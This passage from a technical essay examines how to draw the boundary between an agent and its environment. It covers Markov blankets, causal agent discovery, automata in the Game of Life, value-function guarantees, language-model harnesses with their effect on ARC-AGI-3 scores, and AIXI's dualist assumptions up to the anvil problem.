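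Raja and colleagues raised a different objection in 2021, that some interesting systems have no Markov blankets. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies that in large systems, the probability of finding a blanket between two parts approaches 1 as the number of variables grows. The result concerns "soft" blankets, which may leave a slight dependence between the parts, and a blanket index measures how far each one is from an exact blanket. This is a good answer to the worry that blankets are rare, but it makes choosing a boundary harder. If nearly every way of dividing a large system has an approximate blanket, having one does not single out an agent.

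*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) tries to soften the distinction between blankets as modelling tools and blankets as real boundaries by placing the two views on a continuum. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) argues that the loose definition of blankets obscures the difference between observing and intervening. A creature needs a causal picture of its own boundary to work out what its actions do, and this puts the blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

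### Changing the consequences of an action

An outside observer can also intervene. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

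Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability $p$ and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q$ and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q),$$

and if it chooses left, with 1 minus that probability.

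| Chance of moving the chosen way ($p$) | Chance that the cheese is on the right ($q$) | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

An ordinary causal model of this has three variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for each, which describes how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for position is $p$, the mechanism for getting the cheese is $q$, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's rule for choosing.

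The experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed, and gives the mouse many trials to learn about the change. A change in a single trial would reveal nothing, because the mouse could not know about it. The mouse learns to go left if $q$ drops from 0.9 to 0.1, or if $p$ drops from 0.75 to 0.25. Its rule therefore responds to both of the other mechanisms, although position and cheese come after the choice.

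Two more experiments show why the mouse responds. In the first, the experimenter stops the choice from affecting the mouse's position. If the mouse's rule then stops responding to where the cheese is, the mouse had been adapting for the sake of what its choice led to, and the choice counts as a *decision*. In the second, the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then has no reason to care about the ice, so position was only a means. Getting the cheese is the goal, because the mouse responds to changes in it even though nothing further depends on it.

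Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct decisions, goals and agents under five assumptions. These require, among other things, that every agent always choose optimally and that the experimenter be able to set any mechanism at will. No laboratory experiment with a real mouse meets these conditions. Tom Everitt, a co-author, wrote in a comment on zac_kenton's Alignment Forum post about the work that its main value was in clarifying concepts, and he called the existence of practical algorithms almost irrelevant.

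The procedure finds the interface between agent and environment, not the physical boundary of the body. The decision is the action, and whatever feeds into the decision is the observation. The experiments don't determine whether the mouse's feet belong to the mouse or to the icy floor.

Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on how much of its history we include. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a program that has finished learning is not usually an agent, while the training process that produced it is. Kenton and colleagues admit that this may seem inconvenient, but they think it shows where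 simple agents get their goals. In effect, they settle an ambiguity in the idea of adaptation by requiring the rule to change and not just the output.

### How the answer depends on the variables

Kenton and colleagues concede that whether something is a decision or a goal depends on which other variables are in the model. Their example has three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint. If the modeller leaves out the readings instead, the blueprint is still the decision, but its goal is to produce that thermometer.

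They see no contradiction, because the models describe different relationships. With the blueprint included, the thermometer's mechanism is how a factory turns blueprints into thermometers. Without it, the mechanism is which thermometers get made, and that does change if people start measuring temperature on a different scale. This seems right, but then the experiments' results hold only for a particular list of variables. In the paper's own words, a choice of variables is a frame, which agrees with the argument that agency is frame-dependent.

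Even the number of agents can depend on how detailed the model is. In an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues treat the actor as trying to get a high score from the critic, and the critic as trying to predict rewards accurately. Their procedure finds two agents with different goals in a detailed model, but only one agent, which pursues reward, in a coarser model that leaves out the exchange between actor and critic. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate.

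The procedure can also go wrong when its assumptions fail. If a person and a robot share the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent, even though the robot has to infer what the person wants from their behaviour. Kenton and colleagues count this as an error and hope to correct it. An online review, also titled *discovering agents*, objects that the theory does not determine which variables are mechanisms. One of the paper's examples is a recommendation system that uses a model of its user's preferences. The paper draws this model as an ordinary variable, but the reviewer argues that it is plainly a mechanism.

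### Agents inside the Game of Life

One way to avoid choosing the variables is to study a world whose rules supply them. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, do this in order to formalise the *big world hypothesis*, the idea that an agent is always too small to learn a final best way of dealing with its world and should keep adapting instead. Researchers usually build this in by putting a limit on the agent's memory or computing power. Lewandowski and colleagues derive the limit from the fact that the agent is part of the world. (Earlier work had placed a version of AIXI inside its environment but did not consider learning with limited capacity.)

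Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that are each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules are enough to build a computer that can run any program.

A *substate* is the pattern on some finite set of cells $F$. The *boundary-space* of $F$ covers the other cells that one needs to know in order to work out what the pattern on $F$ will be next. For a single cell, these are its eight neighbours. To predict the cell two steps ahead, one needs the neighbours' neighbours as well, which makes 24 cells. In general, for $k$ steps,

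$$\text{pattern on } F \text{ after } k \text{ steps} = T_F^k\big(\text{pattern on } F \text{ now},\ \text{pattern on } b^k(F) \text{ now}\big),$$

where $b^k(F)$ is the set of boundary cells and $T_F^k$ is a fixed function. A square of 100 cells has a boundary of 44 cells for one step and 300 for five.

Lewandowski and colleagues compare a boundary-space to a Markov blanket, but a boundary-space avoids the problem with the lamp. Together with what is inside now, it has to determine what happens inside next. The lamp meets this condition because it alone determines what the inside copies, and it doesn't matter that the inside and outside share a past.

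An *embedded automaton* is a machine built out of such cells. It has input cells $X$, output cells $Y$ and internal cells $\Theta$. One function computes its output from the input and the internal state, and another updates the internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an automaton faces a POMDP, an environment whose state it cannot fully see, if for some number of steps $k$

$$b^k(\Theta) = X.$$

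The condition requires that the input cells be exactly the cells outside $\Theta$ that can affect it within $k$ steps, so everything that reaches the inside arrives as an observation. The whole grid has the Markov property, since its present pattern determines the next one, but the automaton observes only the part of the grid in $X$. The automaton's outputs are its actions, and its internal cells serve as its memory.

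This condition is demanding. If the internal cells form a 10-by-10 square and $k$ is 1, the input has to be the entire ring of 44 cells around them. An automaton with a sensor on only one side would fail, because a pattern that hit the other side would change its internal cells without passing through the sensor. A real thermostat fails for the same reason when heat damages its circuit board. We could count its whole surface as a sensor, but then heat that destroyed the thermostat would count as an observation.

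The state of this POMDP is also unusual because it is the pattern on the whole grid, which includes the automaton. The state therefore already determines what the automaton does. The proof shows that one can describe the automaton as an agent with a policy, but not that a different policy could have occupied the same cells with everything else unchanged.

The automaton's capacity is limited because it has finitely many internal cells. Ten cells have 1,024 possible patterns, so if the input never changes, the automaton must start to repeat itself within 1,024 steps. More cells raise the limit without removing it, whereas the infinite grid can run any computation. Lewandowski and colleagues add that an automaton cannot be arbitrarily small, so it cannot observe the grid in full detail, and that it may need several steps of the grid to complete one step of its own.

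### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting, which they call *interactivity*. It uses algorithmic complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence:

$$\text{interactivity} = K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour}).$$

Behaviour here means the agent's inputs and outputs together. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because its future is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero because its future is complex but its past does not help predict it. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from what came before. The highest score an agent can reach increases with its capacity.

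They call the claim that this measures continual adaptation a speculative thesis. An obvious difficulty is that a device that endlessly repeats the same thousand random digits gets a high score without ever adapting to anything. It scores high because the next thousand digits are complex on their own but trivial to predict from the last thousand.

Nobody can compute $K$ in general, so the experiments use an approximation that is less vulnerable to this problem. The agent has a predictor of its own future behaviour. The agent's score is the predictor's error with frozen parameters minus its error with continued learning, summed over the next few steps. The repeating device would score zero once the predictor had learned the loop. An agent whose predictor stops learning scores zero by definition, so its poor performance is unsurprising. The result for policies is more informative. If the policy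 stops changing, the predictor can catch up, and the score falls.

In the experiments, the agent had no environment. Its only observation was its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and it tried to choose actions that kept its score high. Lewandowski and colleagues always used a linear predictor, but compared two kinds of network for the policy. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn. Their deep nonlinear network also replaces negative numbers with zero between the multiplications, so it can represent many more functions.

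The nonlinear networks' scores collapsed, and their actions showed no predictable structure. The linear networks kept their scores up by producing actions that rose and fell in slowly changing waves. A frozen predictor could follow these waves for a short time, but only a learning predictor could follow them for long. The linear networks' scores improved slightly with width and a lot with depth.

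Lewandowski and colleagues warn that the training method may explain part of the gap. Updating the policy meant tracing the effects of learning through ten future steps, which made a four-layer network behave like one with forty layers, and such training is often unstable. The linear predictor may also have favoured policies that produce simple waves. The experiments are a useful test of continual learning, but they don't show where boundaries lie, because the researchers fixed the boundary in advance and left nothing outside it.

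### Given variables and chosen variables

The Game of Life comes with its variables, but it has far too many boundaries. Every finite set of cells has a boundary-space, even one that combines half of a moving pattern with a patch of empty grid. The condition $b^k(\Theta) = X$ determines the input cells only after someone has picked the internal cells and the number of steps. The causal experiments, by contrast, give one answer for each list of variables under their assumptions, but someone has to supply the list.

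Combining the two approaches by running the causal experiments on the cells of the grid would reveal no agents. Each cell follows the same fixed rule, and changing one cell's rule would not change any other's, so no mechanism responds to anything. An appendix to *Discovering Agents* shows how such responses can arise, using a program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines. The program's policy in the second round depends on what it won in the first. The modeller can drop the first round's choice and winnings from the model, then merge the two rounds' policies into one variable and their payout rules into another. The merged policy responds to the merged payout rules, so the agent appears only after the modeller has chosen a timescale.

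*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) tries to derive the boundary from physics by treating it as the solution to an optimisation problem. The agent is whatever lies inside the smallest boundary that makes a system most efficient, where efficiency includes the amount of useful work done per unit of information irreversibly processed. This gives a way to compare boundaries. However, efficiency is defined relative to a scale, and which work counts as useful depends on a goal, so both the scale and the goal must be specified before the boundary can be found.

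Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, accepts that measures of agency depend on what counts as outside the system, how far ahead one looks and which policy maintains it. Tsiokos argues that this does not make the measures arbitrary, because these choices are part of specifying a level of description. That is a fair reply to the charge of arbitrariness, but it leaves open which level to use. Spector and Graham (2022) similarly complain that the free energy principle does not identify the variables needed to understand a brain at either a high or a low level.

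None of these methods finds a single boundary without a prior choice of variables or scale. Even after that choice, claims about the system can be wrong. An ordinary thermostat will not adapt to a rewired heater, whichever variables or scale someone chooses. A more modest test of whether a boundary is real would be to try many reasonable sets of variables and see how often they give the same boundary. A cell membrane would probably pass, because chemistry, electricity and mechanics all change sharply there. The edge of a thermostat would probably do worse, since the causal experiments already move it from the device on the wall to the factory that designed it.

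## What changes when the boundary moves

"Moving the boundary" between agent and environment can mean describing the same system differently, altering the system, or crediting a result to a different part of it. Only altering the system can change what it does. Describing it differently can change what a theory implies about it, and crediting a different part can make the same result look like a different achievement.

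### One learner, two guarantees

Programs that learn arcade games from the screen usually shrink, or downsample, the image first. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that this step can belong to the environment, which then supplies small images, or to the agent, which then receives large ones and shrinks them itself. The computer performs the same calculations in both cases, so the program makes the same moves.

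The *optimal value function*, written $Q^*$, changes when the boundary moves. It gives the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and then acts as well as possible. Suppose two screens differ only in a few pixels, which show whether a ball will hit its target, and both shrink to the same small image. For the same action, $Q^*$ can have a different value for each full-size screen, but it has only one value for the small image. An engineer who wants a network to learn $Q^*$ therefore has to specify the boundary first, because it determines which function the network should learn.

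Jiang shows with a small example that this can affect a mathematical guarantee. Two situations, A and B, occur equally often. The only available action earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner chooses from a list of candidate functions, picking the one that predicts the rewards with the smallest squared error. Here the list contains only one function, which always predicts 0.5. If the learner cannot tell A from B, we can also describe this as a single situation in which a fair coin decides the reward. The learner's data and calculations are the same under both descriptions.

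A standard guarantee for such a learner is

$$v \;\ge\; v^* - 2\sqrt{C\,(\varepsilon + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}})}.$$

Here $v$ is the learned policy's average reward and $v^*$ is the best possible average. $C$ measures how well the data cover the available actions and is 1 in this example. The error from limited data is $\varepsilon$, which we can set to zero. The last term, $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$, is the mean squared difference between the true expected rewards and the closest candidate's predictions.

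| | One situation | Two situations |
|---|---|---|
| true expected reward | 0.5 | 1 in A, 0 in B |
| candidate's prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 in both |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ | 0 | 0.25 |
| guaranteed average reward | 0.5 | 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 |
| actual average reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A guarantee of −0.5 is uninformative because no reward in the example is below zero. The learner does no worse under the second description, so the uninformative guarantee results from a flaw in the analysis.

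Ordinary data cannot show which description is right. In a game with a detailed display, hardly any screen appears twice, so a learner that earned 1 on one screen and 0 on another can't tell whether the screens determined the rewards or chance did. Jiang proves that, for some sets of candidate value functions, no amount of such data is enough to determine reliably whether the true one is among them. The same reasoning applies to the *Bellman error*, which measures how far the estimated value of one state is from the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Sutton and Barto had constructed examples in which unlimited data could not determine this error. Jiang considers that unsurprising, because moving the boundary can change the error without changing the data.

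### A guarantee that does not depend on the boundary

Jiang's remedy is to state every assumption in terms of the candidates' predictions and plain averages over the data, without referring to the value of any particular state. A candidate $f^*$ counts as valid if it meets two conditions. Its average prediction must equal the average reward under every policy that the candidates could produce. Any other candidate's extra squared error must also equal its mean squared distance from $f^*$, which ensures that a learner minimising squared error will find $f^*$ or something close to it. The guarantee then becomes

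$$v \;\ge\; v_{f^*} - 2\sqrt{C\varepsilon},$$

where $v_{f^*}$ is the average reward from acting on $f^*$. In the example, the function that always predicts 0.5 is valid under both descriptions, so both give a guarantee of 0.5. Jiang proves a similar result for Fitted Q-Iteration, a method for tasks with many steps and the prototype of DQN.

This has a drawback, which we can show by adding a second button to the game. Suppose that one button earns 1, the other earns 0, and the pixels lost in downsampling show which is which. The best policy earns 1 every time if the state is the full screen, but no policy averages more than 0.5 if the state is the small image. The new guarantee compares the learner only with policies based on its own candidates. If those candidates include only the small image, the learner can fully meet the guarantee by averaging 0.5, even though a sharper image would double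 its reward. The boundary-invariant analysis doesn't compare the two images, and a designer needs that comparison to decide whether to downsample.

Jiang does not recommend giving up the older analyses, which make stronger assumptions and are easier to work with mathematically. The new assumptions also cover every candidate and every policy that the candidates could produce, so checking them in full would take a lot of work. The average reward of a fixed policy, an important quantity, does not depend on where the boundary is drawn. One can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the results.

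### When an expert sees more than a learner

Some procedures that look like redescriptions of a system actually change it. Many planning programs try out several continuations from the current state of a game, so they need to return to that state repeatedly. A program can do this by restoring a copy of the computer's entire memory, or by restarting the game and repeating the same actions until the same observations appear. Both methods count as resetting the state, but they restore different states. The memory copy includes the random number generator, so everything that looked like chance to a player will happen the same way again.

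Suppose a game offers a sure reward of 0.8 or a guess at a simulated coin toss, which earns 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. A planner that copies the game's memory can try "heads", see whether it wins, then restore the copy and try "tails". It can therefore always find the right guess and earn 1. A second program, which sees only the screen, learns by imitating the planner. In the recorded games, the planner guesses heads about half the time and tails the other half, with no pattern visible on the screen. The imitator does the same and earns 0.5 on average. It would earn 0.8 by taking the sure reward, but that choice never appears in the records. Giving more weight to the games that earned the most would not help, because every recorded game earned 1.

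Jiang proves more generally that demonstrations from an optimal expert can be completely useless to a learner that observes less. In this case, no translation can remove the effects of where the boundary is drawn, because the expert has information that the learner lacks.

### From tokens to tool calls

In software built around a language model, such as a system that fixes bugs in programs, the boundary between agent and environment could plausibly be drawn in several places. The model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and reads from a *context window*, which holds a limited amount of text. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *harness* for the software that manages this text, stores information, gives the model access to outside programs and controls what happens after an error.

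| What counts as the agent | A typical action | What it observes | What is left in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| the network's weights | the next token | all the text in the context window | context window, harness, files and tools, user |
| the model with its context window | a message asking to run the program's tests | text that the harness adds | harness, files and tools, user |
| the model with its harness | a completed tool call, with the tests run | the test results | files and tools, user |
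| the whole system with its files and tools | delivery of the corrected program | the user's requests and replies | user |

Even the first row is a simplification. The network only assigns a probability to each possible token, and another piece of software draws a token using those probabilities. If that software counts as part of the environment, the agent's action is the list of probabilities.

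For a fixed system, these rows are descriptions of the same events, and one can calculate the larger actions from the smaller ones. Suppose that, with probability 0.6, the model's private reasoning leads it to suspect a typing error, after which it runs the tests with probability 0.9. Otherwise it suspects a missing file and runs the tests with probability 0.5. At the level of tool calls, its policy runs the tests with probability

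$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.74.$$

At the token level, the reasoning is a series of actions, and earlier tokens come back to the model as input. At the tool level, it is an internal process that doesn't appear in the policy. The calculation can't be reversed, because many different patterns of reasoning could give the same 0.74.

A redescription can still change the task by accident. Suppose a designer uses a discount factor of 0.99 per step. A careful repair takes 600 tokens and earns a reward of 1, while a hasty one takes 100 tokens and earns 0.5. Both use two tool calls. If each token is a step, the careful repair is worth $0.99^{600}$, or about 0.002, and the hasty one about 0.18. If each tool call is a step, they are worth 0.98 and 0.49, so the best policy changes from hasty to careful. The designer should have adjusted the discount when the steps became longer. To match a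 factor of 0.99 per token, a tool call that takes 300 tokens to produce needs a factor of $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.05, and a shorter one needs a larger factor, so the discount can't be the same for every tool call.

Changing the harness is a different matter, because it can change which actions exist. Menzo and colleagues compare two ways of handling badly formed tool calls. Some systems let the model write any call, check it afterwards and return an error message if it is invalid. Others restrict the choice of tokens as the model writes, so that it can't produce an invalid call at all. In the first design, a malformed call is an action with an error message as its observation. In the second, the set $A$ of complete calls doesn't contain it. The weights may be identical, but the two systems behave differently. (Neither design prevents a well-formed call that makes no scientific sense.)

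### The same model in two harnesses

A harness can affect how much a model achieves. In 2024, SWE-agent gave language models special commands for viewing and editing code, and the models fixed more software bugs than they did with an ordinary command line. Recent comparisons on a set of puzzle games show that the effect can be large.

The games belong to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test in which players receive no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by exploring. Its designers found that people can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, uses two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's maker. These features preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarise a long conversation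 so that it can continue, which is called *compaction*.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to an ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller comparison for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, with scores at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

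| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize's headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort. At maximum effort the gap is 35.9 points, and at low effort it is 80.5. ARC Prize doesn't average its scores over repeated runs, so a difference of a point or two means little, but gaps this wide at every level are unlikely to be due to chance. The adapter also roughly halved the number of tokens used in the games that Astra solved both with and without it.

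An earlier experiment suggests why. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders investigated the low scores of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When they kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from high scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this result. Bigio and Sanders report no separate scores for the two changes, so their relative importance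 is unknown.

These results come from two different systems, rather than one system described in two ways. The weights compute the same function from text to token probabilities in both harnesses, but the harness determines which text they receive. After a hundred moves, one harness supplies the model's earlier conclusions about the rules, and the other supplies only what the model put in its notes. The two systems therefore act on different bounded summaries of the game's history, and so have different policies from that history to the next move.

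If the harness counts as part of the agent, two agents played the same games; if it counts as part of the environment, one agent faced two environments, only one of which returned its earlier reasoning. Both descriptions are correct and imply the same scores, though the control rule favours the second because the model cannot rewrite the harness at will. Astra's notes show that the choice matters little. Astra wrote them in a compact notation it had invented, and one note recorded the turn, the player's position, the direction the player faced and that the player carried nothing. Such a note is an observation for the weights and a memory for the larger system, much as Otto's notebook can count as either.

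### Who gets the credit

People can agree on a score and still disagree about whether the model or the harness deserves credit for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the harness too much credit. Retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only to 38.3%, although that was on the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder. Getting close to 100% took a better model as well as the harness.

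Astra scored 17.5% with low effort in the Standard harness and 98.6% with maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, a difference of 81.1 points. The table shows what each change does in a given set-up, but there is no single correct way to divide the total between effort and harness, because the split depends on which we change first. If we raise the effort first, effort contributes 45.2 points and the harness 35.9. If we change the harness first, it contributes 80.5 points and effort only 0.6. This is partly because no score can exceed 100%, so the first change leaves less for the second to add. Extra effort may also matter more in the Standard harness because the model has to work out much of the game again at every move.

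ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare models under equal conditions. When OpenAI published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings for that reason, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize also thinks a future AI with general human-level abilities should be able to solve the games by deciding for itself what to write down. OpenAI prefers tests that use the settings its customers use, and says its models learned to work with their earlier reasoning available.

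This last point makes it hard to claim that a common harness measures the model alone. A harness that discards reasoning handicaps a model that learned to rely on that reasoning more than it handicaps one that learned to keep good notes. The Standard harness therefore measures how well a model works under one set of conditions. This is worth knowing, but it is not the ability of the weights by themselves, since weights cannot play a game without some harness.

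Comparisons with people raise the same problem. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize credits the results to the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no such tools. That is reasonable, but the testers could also remember their thinking from the previous move, which the model can't do in the Standard harness unless it writes that thinking down. If the aim is to match human conditions, the Provider Adapter may well be the fairer of the two official set-ups.

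What counts as an action also affects comparisons. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. An action here is a move in the game, and ARC Prize treats the available moves as part of the task and gives people the same ones. Neither Astra's tokens nor human thoughts between moves count as actions, so the comparison fairly measures how much experience of a game each player needs, but it doesn't show that Astra needed less computation.

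A change of harness can also look like progress in the model. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, an apparent gain of 92 points. But the GPT-5.6 figure comes from the official harness that OpenAI criticised, and the GPT-6 figure matches Astra's score with the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, Astra's best score was 62.7%, about 55 points above GPT-5.6. This smaller gain is still very large, and it is the better estimate of how much the model improved.

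Menzo and colleagues recommend recording the model, harness and tools separately and changing one at a time, so that researchers can trace a change in results to a single cause. They warn that most systems in their field, particle physics, bind these parts together, which makes such comparisons impossible. Their approach would let anyone who wanted to move the boundary work out which results belonged on each side of it, though it would not settle which parts should be called the "agent".

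## The agent placed outside its world

The usual theory assumes that only actions and percepts cross the boundary around a language model, wherever the designer draws it. An agent for which this is strictly true is a *dualist agent*. It stands outside its environment, so nothing in the environment can alter its policy. Arbital's page *Cartesian agent* contrasts this with a human being, who is made of the same kind of atoms as everything else. Eating the wrong mushroom changes how a person thinks, and an anvil that lands on someone's head destroys the brain that would have felt the impact. AIXI is the most powerful dualist theory, so it best shows what a theory gains and loses by leaving such events out.

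### AIXI term by term

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a model of the best possible agent for an unknown environment. No computer can run it, but its definition is short. For a history $h$, let $\nu(h)$ be the product of the environment's terms if the environment is $\nu$, and let $\lambda(h)$ be the product of the agent's terms under the policy $\lambda$. AIXI's beliefs are a mixture of environments,

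$$\xi(h) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(h),$$

and its policy is the one that does best according to that mixture:

$$\lambda^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\lambda}\; \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma_k \sum_{h_k} r_k\,\lambda(h_k)\,\xi(h_k).$$

The mixture covers every environment that a computer program can specify. $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. In the second formula, $h_k$ runs over all histories of $k$ steps, $r_k$ is the last reward in that history, and $\gamma_k$ is the discount for that step. The product $\lambda(h_k)\,\xi(h_k)$ is the probability of the history if the agent follows $\lambda$. The sum is therefore the expected discounted reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses essentially this definition before extending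 it to goals other than reward.

Suppose there are only two possible environments, and the agent acts for ten steps with no discounting. At each step it can press a left button, which always gives a reward of 0.6, or a right button. The right button gives 0 in the "dud" environment, which takes 2 bits to describe, and 1 in the "jackpot" environment, which takes 4 bits. The environments' weights are 1/4 and 1/16, or 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to sum to 1.

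| Policy | Total in dud | Total in jackpot | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| always left | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| always right | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| right once, then whichever button pays more | 5.4 | 10 | 6.32 |

Pressing the right button once has an expected reward of only 0.2, so an agent that maximized only the next reward would never try it. AIXI tries it because what it learns is useful for nine more steps. With fewer than six steps left, it would stay with the left button. AIXI's definition has no separate rule for curiosity or learning. The result of one press rules out one of the environments by reducing its $\nu(h)$ to zero, and AIXI then chooses its actions using only the other environment.

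### What dualism makes possible

AIXI is extremely general. It needs neither states with the Markov property nor an environment whose rules stay the same, and any task will do if someone can express it in rewards. It is also an excellent predictor. Since $2^{-K(\nu)}\nu(h)$ is one of the terms in $\xi(h)$, the mixture can never be smaller than that term, and taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(h) \;\le\; -\log_2 \nu(h) + K(\nu).$$

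Each logarithm measures, in bits, how badly a predictor has done so far. The agent's predictions are therefore at most 4 bits worse in total than those of the jackpot hypothesis, however long the agent lives. The same holds for every other hypothesis, with its own $K$ in place of 4. Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that this bound holds even if none of the hypotheses is true.

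The results about action are weaker. AIXI has the highest possible score on the measure in *Universal Intelligence*, which averages an agent's reward over computable environments, but Demski and Garrabrant consider this close to a restatement of the definition. They cite a better result for a variant that acts somewhat randomly, which eventually does as well as possible in any environment that a computer program with access to random numbers could produce. AIXI itself has no such guarantee, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Jan Leike showed that a badly chosen language can make AIXI repeat one action forever. In the button example, the language might have a very short description of a world where pressing the right button ends all reward. The agent would then never press it, so it would never find out that it was wrong.

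Wyeth's blog post *responses to all criticisms of aixi* defends this as reasonable caution for an agent with those beliefs. That is fair, but it means AIXI is the best agent only relative to the beliefs it starts with.

A less obvious advantage is that the agent never has to think about itself. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to Alexei, who plays a video game and can consider every button he might press without wondering how his brain works. Each of AIXI's hypotheses predicts what would follow from any action, even one AIXI will not take. Suppose instead that an agent inside its world can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it works out from its own program that it will take the five. The probability that it takes the ten is then zero, so the usual formula for the expected value of taking the ten divides by zero. AIXI avoids this because its hypotheses assign no probabilities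 to its actions.

### Worlds too small to contain the agent

Real agents are *embedded*, meaning they are parts of the world they act on. The critics' objection to AIXI on this ground combines several objections, which don't all have the same answer.

One problem is that AIXI is too large to fit in its own hypotheses. They are all computable and AIXI is not, so none of them describes a world with AIXI in it. Soares (2015) explains in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that a smaller, computable version has the same problem. If an agent considers a thousand short programs and runs each for up to a million steps per turn, it may need a billion steps per turn, and so may any world that contains it. But its hypotheses describe only worlds that take at most a million steps per turn, so it gives zero probability to its own existence.

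Defenders can answer that an agent can predict well without a true hypothesis, as the bound above shows. A small mind can also understand a large thing in outline, as when an astronomer knows the laws that govern a galaxy but can't calculate where each star will go. Demski and Garrabrant agree that this is possible, but they add that such an agent is uncertain about the consequences of its own beliefs, whereas AIXI's calculations require it to know them all. Without a true hypothesis, an agent's beliefs can also swing back and forth forever, and nobody has shown that AIXI would act well in that case.

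Soares also describes a game that the formalism cannot express. A box holds ten prizes. It will give an agent one of them, or all ten if the agent can break a code, which takes a great deal of computing. The box also contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Two agents with the same policy $\lambda$ could get different rewards because one computes more efficiently and stays cooler. No environment function $e$ can represent this, since $e$ depends only on the history and the action.

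Wyeth finds the heat example far-fetched. Heat may rarely matter that much, but the time an agent takes to think often does, as it did in the live video games. A model can account for this delay by letting the world keep changing while the agent decides, but that doesn't cover everything else a running computer does to its surroundings.

### The anvil problem

AIXI has no hypothesis in which an event in the world could change its own computation. A robot built this way might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen. Critics call this the *anvil problem*.

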